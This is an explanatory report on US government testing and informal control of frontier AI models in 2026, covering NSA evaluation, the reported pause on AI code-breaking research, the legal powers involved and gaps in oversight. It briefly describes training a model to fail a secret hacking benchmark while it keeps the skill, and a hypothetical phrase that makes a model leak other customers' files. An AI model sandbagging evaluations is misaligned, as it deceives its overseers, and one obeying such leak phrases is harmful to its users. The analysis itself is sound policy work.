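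The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A month later, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*. Conner's unanswered questions included which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### What does CAISI still test?

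The NSA did not take over all of CAISI's work. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, CAISI expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

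Despite the pause, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, quoted the finding in an August letter to the Commerce Secretary. But he complained that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He also cited reports that it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

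In October the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI. It is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

| | NSA | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Known subjects | Hacking ability | Hacking ability, chemistry and other risks |
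| Chinese models | No published evaluations under the order | Published evaluations, including one of Kimi K3 |
| Decides which models are covered | Yes, through its director | No |
| Publication | Benchmark and threshold classified | Some results public since June, fewer than before |

CAISI and the NSA therefore overlap on hacking. If they tested the same American model and reached different conclusions, the NSA director's decision would count under the order, and the public might never learn of the disagreement. Budd asked the White House to let the two work together and let CAISI publish its research where possible. He thought the NSA's expertise was essential for national security, but that published results also help companies and researchers improve their own tests.

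Leadership changes have also weakened CAISI. One leader lost the post after four days in April, and a successor resigned in July after three months, according to Khanna. A developer choosing where to send its next model may prefer the agency with stable leadership and authority over the threshold.

### Has the administration rejected any models?

On 6 December 2026 the news site Axios reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them, and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article was mainly about a reported request that companies pause some research on breaking encryption.

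VandeHei did not name the rejected models, date the decisions or cite a source for the claim. Because the claim refers only to the "administration", it is also unclear whether the NSA made those decisions. Officials are known to have intervened before or after the release of several models in 2026. The table compares those cases with the claim.

| Model | What happened | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|
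| Claude Mythos Preview | The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to share it with 70 more organisations | Partly; officials objected to wider access but the model stayed in use |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The government imposed export controls in June, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers | Yes; the government had them pulled back, though they later returned |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI first limited it to partners, whom officials reportedly approved one by one, before the wider release in July | Partly; officials slowed it |
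| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google gave the government access before releasing it in July | No |

The June restriction is the best public evidence for the "pulled back" claim. But the Commerce Department imposed it, according to Gao, and it came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It shows that the government was willing to take a model off the market, but not that the NSA's benchmark led to the decision. Forlini reported that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they returned to the market.

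The "rejected" half of the claim has no public support. A rejection before release would leave little public evidence, because the developer would announce nothing and the government could keep the test results secret. Under the order, an NSA rejection would have no legal force, so the word may describe a request that a company accepted. VandeHei had been talking to people in Washington and San Francisco that week and may have learned of such cases from them. The claim is plausible but unproven until a second outlet, a company or an official confirms a case.

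The NSA responded two days later that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked for the encryption pause (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). Such a general denial is hard to compare with a claim about particular models.

The June restriction also raises doubts about the voluntary process. The government imposed it ten days after Trump signed the order, before the benchmark or the framework was due. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, argues that the administration might therefore pre-empt its own testing window. A developer that gives the NSA its full 30 days to test a model has no assurance that officials will not restrict it afterwards.

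### Should the tests stay secret?

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret. Unlike with most benchmarks, a company might prefer a low score on this one, because a covered model faces more scrutiny and possibly a delay. A company that knew the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them while the model kept the ability to carry out similar attacks, and one that knew the threshold could aim just below it. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, and if a model has memorised the answers, its score is a poor measure of its real skill. The tasks might also include flaws in government systems that the NSA has not yet repaired.

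Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the benchmark. It may be too easy, so that it covers models no more dangerous than those already available, or it may miss a new kind of attack. Researchers often find such errors in public benchmarks by repeating the tests, but only people with clearances could repeat the NSA's. In the dispute over Mythos, for example, Warner and the unnamed official disagreed about whether the model had broken into classified systems or had only found flaws in them. That difference could determine whether a model passes the threshold, and the public has no way to check which account is right.

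The case for hiding the framework is weaker. The framework sets out how companies submit models, how officials protect them and how trusted partners are chosen. Publishing these details wouldn't help a model cheat on a hacking test, and companies outside the process need them to plan their releases. Critics told Nolan that Washington, by keeping the framework private, may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but start-ups that haven't seen the rules can't prepare for them. Five Democratic senators also asked the White House to explain how it evaluates models, according to Gao.

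Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A columnist at the news site Semafor accepted the comparison with medicines and cars, whose approval tests are not secret, but suspected that the government did not yet have much to hide. On that view, the science of testing models is too young for a settled rulebook. But a method that is still being developed needs outside criticism more than a mature one does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes results on "institutional faith" instead of evidence they can verify.

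The government could keep the current questions and threshold classified and still publish the framework, a general description of the tests, and a yearly count of the models it had examined and covered. It could also release questions once they were no longer useful, and let researchers with security clearances from outside the NSA repeat a sample of its tests. With a yearly count, readers could at least have compared the "several models" in the Axios report with an official number.

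## Can the agencies make a company stop or comply?

American security agencies have no general power to make an AI company stop a line of research. They can ask it to stop, and a company that depends on the government for contracts, export licences and warnings about spies has good reasons to agree. In late 2026 the NSA reportedly asked three developers to pause research on breaking encryption, and all three reportedly did so without a public order or a court case.

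### The encryption case

Most encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers, but if they are large enough, nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. RSA, a common encryption system, is secure only while that remains true. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also common, relies on a different problem. Mathematicians have not proved that either problem is hard, but they trust both because decades of attempts to solve them quickly have failed. A faster method would weaken every system that relies on the problem, and whoever had it could also read messages recorded years earlier.

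Large quantum computers could solve both problems, if anyone builds them. NIST has therefore published "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. AI made the switch more urgent in 2026. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

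The fullest account of what followed is a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Three companies tell the NSA and CAISI about their progress | VandeHei, without a named source |
| Date unclear | The administration asks them to pause | VandeHei and Geo News, without named sources |
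| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed person, in Geo News |
| November | Google's cryptography research almost stops | Two unnamed people, in Geo News |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption | Official announcement |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they found weaknesses | Joint statement |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology | Official statement |

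The NSA's announcement of 2 December, which the software developer Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, credited frontier companies with disclosing discoveries that affect encryption now in use, but did not describe the discoveries. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people after receiving a briefing to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials nevertheless said there was no immediate threat.

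Three days later Anthropic (2026) published its joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. The statement does not mention a pause or a request for one.

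### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

Several news organisations reported a request from the NSA. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's behest, according to Geo News. A day later, the Financial Times reported that the NSA wanted further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency, according to a timeline in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* by the cryptographer Grubbs (2026). These reports may share sources, so they may not confirm one another independently. They also differ on how firm the request was. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive, but adds that the NSA's legal authority to issue one is unclear.

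The NSA did not confirm the request, as DiMolfetta noted, but said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", as quoted by The Straits Times. That statement does not settle whether it made the request. An agency could ask for a pause in one field and still deny slowing technology if it believed that protecting the work would help American technology overall.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has come closest of any named person to confirming the reports. In a podcast interview broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government "correctly has decided" that it gets to make decisions about who sees what and when. He did not describe a particular request. The NSA probably did ask, but outsiders cannot tell exactly what it asked for. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had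 complied, while Reuters's sources said all three had.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules and had shared its proposals with the companies. Under these, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would be less able to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

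### Is a pause a good idea?

The best argument for a pause is that moving banks, phones and government networks to new encryption takes years, while a software maker can often repair an ordinary flaw within days. Anyone who learns of a weakness in the old encryption in the meantime can use it. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it for its own code-breaking. A mathematical attack, like a training method, can be short enough to pass on in conversation.

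But foreign companies can do the research too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign AI companies would carry on. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

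Cryptographers also test new encryption by attacking it. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites Anthropic's AI-assisted work on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. That work raised questions about the safety margins of some lattice-based systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say the lattice work is unrelated to the weaknesses they reported to the government. If companies stopped such work, engineers would be moving the internet to replacement encryption that fewer people had tried to break.

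The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. If it learned of an attack first, it could use the attack against foreign governments before anyone fixed the weakness. Castro recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Cryptographers therefore have reason to doubt that the agency would always put repairs first.

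A short pause on one known attack, ending once the most important systems have moved to new encryption, is fairly easy to defend, unlike a permanent clearance rule for a branch of mathematics. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and forbid them to see it.

The companies have meanwhile restricted what their customers may do. By 8 December Anthropic had banned the use of Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems it relies on. Grubbs reports that the company expects the change to affect less than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus models, but accepts that the ban may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. Anthropic imposed these limits through its own terms of use, so the government did not need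 a legal power to impose them.

### How the NSA tried to restrain academic cryptographers

The NSA had a similar dispute with universities almost 50 years ago. In the mid-1970s academics began to publish work on strong encryption, a subject that governments had largely kept to themselves. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing such work might break the arms-export rules. Meyer did not mention his employer, and the NSA said he had acted on his own. The conference that concerned him went ahead that autumn. Martin Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because the university was less sure that it could protect students from prosecution.

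In April 1978 the NSA had the patent office impose secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners had developed in Seattle. The inventors faced up to two years in prison if they discussed their work. The press and Davida's university protested both orders, and the government lifted them within months.

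Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication on cryptography could harm national security and asked academics for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, the NSA could ask for changes, and authors would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

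Some researchers took part, and the NSA objected to few papers. The system did not stop the field from growing. Cryptographers started an annual research conference in 1981, and companies soon sold products based on the published work. The weakness of informal control became clear in 1989. The NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox, and Xerox decided not to publish it, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

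In 1993 the government tried to shape commercial encryption with the Clipper Chip, a device that would have let officials obtain the keys to users' messages. Castro writes that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

These efforts failed mainly because the knowledge was spread among many people who wanted to publish and needed little equipment. In frontier AI, by contrast, three companies own the models that made the recent discoveries. They already keep their methods secret, and they can block a type of request for all their customers at once. A voluntary request to three chief executives can therefore achieve more than a voluntary review of papers from hundreds of academics. Grubbs fears that the NSA could use such requests to end independent cryptography research without winning a legal argument. The risk for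 the NSA is that researchers in other countries will use models it cannot influence.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

If a company refused a request, the government would need a legal power to compel it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the NSA used against Davida and Nicolai, applies to patent applications. If an agency such as the Department of War tells the patent office that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep it secret. The government can renew the order each year. Inventors under an order can claim compensation for losses it causes, but those who break it can lose their patent rights and go to prison.

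The Act would probably not reach an AI company's code-breaking research, because the company would not apply for a patent. American courts do not allow patents on abstract mathematical ideas, and an invention needs a human inventor, which may rule out an attack that a model found largely by itself. A patent would also require the company to publish a method it wants to hide. Even a valid order would forbid disclosure but not stop further research. The Act is more useful against a company that wants to patent a new encryption chip.

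### Export controls

Export law gives the government its strongest existing power over AI companies. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Sharing controlled knowledge with a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, without first consulting the public. Companies have fewer ways to challenge export decisions in court than most other regulations.

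The rule on foreign citizens may help explain why Anthropic responded to the export controls of June 2026 by disabling two models for American customers too. A company with millions of users cannot easily check each one's nationality.

The department could require a developer to obtain a licence before sharing a new attack on encryption with its foreign staff. The export rules already cover some code-breaking equipment and the technology needed to develop it, though lawyers could dispute whether a mathematical idea counts as such technology. A licence requirement would disrupt a laboratory that employs many foreigners, but American employees could continue the work. The department, not the NSA, would decide whether to require a licence.

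Published information and "fundamental research" are normally exempt from the rules. Fundamental research is work whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university team that plans to publish has a good claim to this exemption, while a developer that keeps its methods secret has a weaker one. Agreeing to the NSA's conditions could weaken the developer's claim further, so a company that cooperates voluntarily might give the government more legal power over its research.

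### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to put government orders ahead of others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically. The Act also lets the government demand information from companies about their industry. President Biden used this power in his 2023 order on AI, since revoked, to require reports from developers of powerful models.

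The Act is mainly a way to make companies produce things, so it is poorly suited to making them stop. The government could argue that it may allocate a developer's computing power to defence work, which would leave less for other research. But using that power to ban research on a subject would go well beyond the Act's usual purpose, and courts are often sceptical when officials claim a broad new power under an old statute.

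The information power fits the NSA's proposal for a first look much better. Officials might demand a description of a company's code-breaking results, arguing that the military depends on the affected encryption. The company could reply that a demand for unpublished research goes further than a survey of industrial capacity. The outcome is uncertain, but the government would have a more plausible case than for a ban.

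### Classifying a company's own discovery

The government generally cannot classify a weakness that a developer finds with its own staff, money and computers, just as it cannot classify a commercial model. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, but an attack on common encryption plainly has one.

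Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection with the government. Congress has passed no similar law for cryptography or AI.

A company can give up some of this protection. If the NSA pays for part of the research, the contract can make the results classified. If the NSA shares a secret method, any report that combines it with the company's own findings may also be secret. Employees who accept clearances sign lifelong agreements not to disclose classified information, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. The NSA cannot simply classify a mathematician's independent discovery, but it could gain control over much of the mathematician's later work if the proposed rule made a clearance a condition of doing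 it.

### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including scientific papers. Courts are especially hostile to orders that stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

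Encryption cases in the 1990s extended this protection to computer code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued when officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government could still argue that a working attack on everyone's encryption is more dangerous than Bernstein's program, which protected messages.

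Constitutional protection is less certain for unpublished research. A ban on running a certain type of experiment could look like an ordinary restriction on conduct, as with rules for handling dangerous viruses, while a ban on using a computer to think about number theory is closer to a restriction on speech. Courts have not settled which kind of restriction a ban on AI research would be.

Officials also cannot avoid the First Amendment by threatening a company informally. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a regulator may not coerce private businesses into punishing or suppressing someone's speech, though officials may still try to persuade them. To win, a company would have to show that an NSA request came with a threat, and it is unlikely to sue an agency that it has publicly agreed with. An academic who lost access to a model would find it even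 harder to win. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed because they could not tie the restrictions on their posts closely enough to government pressure. The academic would face the same problem, since Anthropic can say that it wrote its own policy. If the request stayed secret, the academic would also have difficulty knowing whom to sue, which is partly a problem of oversight.

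### Contracts as a source of pressure

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In Section 3(b) of NSPM-11, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Federal contracts usually already let the government cancel at will, as long as it pays for work done. Section 3(b) adds an instruction to use such powers, so a contracting officer who might have tolerated a disagreement now has a reason to act on it.

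The provision should not apply to a company just because it declines a security partnership, since under NSPM-11 agencies are to work with "willing" companies. Refusing to pause commercial research also does not obviously conflict with the memorandum, which is mostly about the military's use of AI. But the administration makes the first judgement about what counts as a conflict, so a company with large defence contracts might agree to a request rather than risk having its refusal treated as one.

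### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude for use on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. Officials replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support.

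In February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened either to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude on the Pentagon's terms or to label the company a "supply chain risk". The threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger. Anthropic did not comply. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which the Pentagon formally imposed the following week.

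Congress created the supply-chain powers mainly to keep hostile states from sabotaging or spying through government technology. The powers let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from certain contracts. Hegseth went further, announcing that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. That would have ended the company's government sales and also put pressure on its customers, investors and cloud providers.

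Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California granted a preliminary injunction blocking Trump's instruction and one of the designations while the case continued. She found that the government was probably punishing the company for publicly criticising its position, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it reviewed the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a conflict.

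Neither ruling finally decided whether the designations were lawful. They showed that a company can quickly obtain protection from some forms of retaliation, but may remain shut out of military work while it waits for a final judgment. They also left the government free to stop buying Claude for ordinary contractual reasons. Judge Lin objected to punishment that went beyond choosing another supplier.

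The dispute did not end all cooperation. The NSA, which is part of the Department of War, reportedly tested Mythos while Anthropic was still in court against the department. Each side had something the other needed. A smaller developer without a model the government especially wanted would have found it harder to refuse.

### What would Congress make compulsory?

Three proposals in Congress would give the government binding powers over frontier models, though none had become law by 4 December. The AI news publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate models and could block dangerous ones. Developers could no longer avoid evaluation by declining to take part, as they can under the NSA's pre-release process.

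The proposals differ in how much control they would give the government. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would act mainly through evaluations and its power to block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. Trump's June order says it does not create this kind of licensing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow.

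A power to block releases would not have dealt with the encryption case, because OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses with unreleased models. Evaluators working inside the companies might have learned of the findings early, and a limit on capabilities might have slowed the research. Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act provides for either measure. All three would put the main decisions in a civilian department, although the NSA has more code-breaking experience and would presumably still advise it.

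Binding powers could also protect companies. A developer given a formal order would know which official had made the decision and under what law, and could normally ask a court to review it. A private request offers none of these protections. But a regulator with power over every major release could also make informal requests, which developers would find even harder to refuse.

Some in the industry want to go further. Grubbs reports that on 8 December Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested that the government might reserve the most dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for public institutions and national laboratories. Smith also called for compulsory government testing. Large companies could probably adapt to such rules more easily than start-ups, and Grubbs expects firms like Google and Oracle to negotiate exceptions.

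None of the proposals would help with the current encryption problem. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, in mid-2028 at the earliest. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to replace the vulnerable encryption in their own systems by mid-2027.

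## Who oversees the agencies?

Congress's two intelligence committees have the best outside view of what American agencies do for AI companies and ask of them, but they rely heavily on what officials tell them. Inspectors general work inside the agencies and can search their records, though they usually need a reason to look. The other checks would probably miss an informal request to a company, or an unpublished judgement on a model, unless someone involved revealed it.

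| Check | What it can see | An informal request to a company | An unpublished judgement on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Classified documents, budgets and closed briefings | If officials report it or a member asks | Probably, on request |
| Inspectors general | Their agency's records and staff | If someone complains or an audit covers it | If they review the testing |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
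| Courts | Cases that someone brings | If a company or user sues | If it has legal consequences |
| Information requests | Agency records that no exemption covers | Rarely | Almost never |
| Whistleblowers | What they see at work | If one takes part | If one takes part |
| Press | What sources disclose | Yes, in the encryption case | Only in outline so far |

### Congress

The committees exist partly because of a secret arrangement between the government and three telegraph companies. From 1945 to 1975, the companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, including Americans' messages, at the government's request and without warrants. A Senate investigation under Frank Church helped to expose the practice, and the Senate created its permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976. Church's archive became eligible for release in October 2026, and the committee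 has told the CIA to prioritise declassifying it.

By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Members can question agency heads in private and help set a budget whose details are secret. The administration requested $81.9 billion for national intelligence for 2027. Senior members evidently hear about some unpublished tests, since Senator Warner attributed his account of Mythos to the NSA's director.

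An agency's request to a company is easier for congressional committees to miss. The NSA could treat such a request as part of its work protecting government systems and argue that it was not an intelligence activity. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA, while other committees oversee CAISI, so a request involving both agencies could go unreviewed. The NSA reportedly asked developers to pause code-breaking research, and it is unclear whether any committee knew of this before the press found out.

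Members who learn a secret can withhold money or change the law, but they generally can't tell the public why. Debate inside the committee can also be restricted. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, proposed two amendments to the classified part of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill. The chairman ruled that Wyden had filed them too late, and the Republican majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden said he had submitted them five days ahead and could not remember a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, partly because of the classified activities themselves. No public information connects those activities with AI.

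Wyden also called the bill a "dramatic retreat" from oversight because it would end Senate confirmation for several intelligence posts, including the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. The committee wants that director to help write the strategy for warning AI companies about spies. However, according to the bill text from the U.S. Congress, the bill would add Senate confirmation for the NSA's deputy director. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed with Wyden about the bill as a whole, and his office (2026) described it as "meaningful oversight".

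Senators can question nominees on the public record during confirmation, although the answers can contain little information. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) published written answers from Jay Clayton, then the nominee for Director of National Intelligence. When asked about limits on the president's power to label domestic groups as terrorists, Clayton replied that giving the president legal advice would not be the director's role.

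Oversight of spending is also weak. The House intelligence bill includes a complaint that agencies spend a "significant" amount that they do not document in their budget requests, according to Federal News Network. Only one intelligence agency has ever received a clean financial audit. A committee that cannot follow an agency's spending will struggle to find a small programme for AI companies that it has not been told about.

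### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general is an official inside a department or agency who investigates waste, abuse and lawbreaking. The NSA, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department each have one, and another covers the whole intelligence community. Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff, so they could check whether the NSA followed its own procedures when it judged a model. They could also subpoena a company's documents, but a phone call from a senior official to a chief executive may leave no record.

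The independence of inspectors general is also in doubt. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, who can investigate the NSA. *The Anti-Corruption Tracker* (Schulkin, Markopoulos and Nir, 2026), on the legal site Just Security, is a running list of such changes. To protect vital security interests, the Director of National Intelligence can also stop an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general, but must then tell the congressional intelligence committees.

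An intelligence employee who objects to a request can report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who may pass it to Congress. The law defines such a concern as a serious abuse or violation of law, and excludes disagreements about policy. An official who thought it unwise to ask a company to stop its research might have no urgent concern to report, because asking is generally legal.

If the inspector general does not support the complaint, the employee can still approach the committees, but must first get instructions from the Director of National Intelligence on how to do so securely. A director could block the complaint by never replying. Under Section 306 of S. 4615, the employee could go ahead after seven days without a reply. Wyden welcomed this change but pointed out that whistleblowers who fear retaliation may not want the director to see their complaint. The committee voted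 9 to 8 against Wyden's proposal for wider protection.

These rules do little for employees of an AI company that has no intelligence contract. Such an employee may be the only person outside the agency who heard what an official said.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent federal body whose members can see classified material. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct formal business. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member in office. Two of the three challenged their removals in court.

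James writes in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (Brennan Center, 2026) that Trump dismissed the two board members without cause and that the case could affect how other agencies work. Their case is difficult because, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the Supreme Court ended protection against dismissal for members of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The two could argue that their board is different because it reviews and advises but does not regulate.

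A victory for them would be of limited help, because Congress created the board to review action against terrorism, and protecting AI from foreign states is mostly a different subject. A full board might examine a surveillance programme that collected chatbot conversations. But it would have little basis for examining a test of a model's hacking ability or a request to delay a release, unless Congress widened its remit.

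### Courts, information requests and the press

Judges can act only when someone brings a case. A developer could challenge an order, but would have less to challenge if an official had only asked for help. Courts normally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. The NSA director's finding that a model is "covered" does not oblige the developer to do anything, so a court might decline to hear a complaint about it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, rules on surveillance and has no general role in supervising requests about research.

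Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can withhold classified information and companies' confidential business information. A 1959 law also lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, and the NSA may decline even to confirm that a record exists. That law does not cover CAISI, so researchers have a better chance of obtaining its testing agreements. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers, which makes requests made by the White House even harder to trace.

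Most of what the public knows about informal pressure has come from journalists, including the reported encryption pause and the claim that officials had rejected several models. Their sources can choose which facts to reveal, and a reporter cannot repeat a classified test to check whether an official described it fairly. Company employees without clearances can usually describe an unclassified request without breaking a secrecy law, though they may breach their contracts. If the NSA required clearances for sensitive cryptography research, as it reportedly proposed, journalists would lose some of these sources.

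### Protecting systems and breaking into them

The NSA defends American computers and breaks into foreign ones, and the two often run the same software. If the agency finds a flaw in an operating system, it can tell the maker, who will repair it for everyone, including foreign targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it for spying, which leaves American users exposed.

The government settles such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. Under rules published in November 2017, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies have five working days to respond. Their representatives then discuss how many people use the product, how easily an enemy could find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw would be for intelligence. If they disagree, a review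 board votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

A government that keeps a software flaw secret so that it can exploit it also depends on keeping its own tools secret. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for more than five years and built a tool to exploit it. Unknown hackers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. The following month, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many users had not installed it.

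The public has little evidence about how the process works in practice. An official summary for 2023 reported 39 disclosed flaws but left out how many the government kept secret.

AI makes the process harder in two ways. Models now find flaws far faster than the process was built to handle, as Project Glasswing showed. AI systems also have unusual weaknesses. Suppose the NSA discovers a phrase that makes an American company's model reveal other customers' files, and the model's customers include a foreign ministry and an American hospital. If the NSA tells the developer, it loses a way to read the ministry's files, but if it keeps quiet, another attacker may use the phrase against the hospital. The developer may also be unable to remove the weakness completely, because it comes from the model's training rather than from a faulty line of code.

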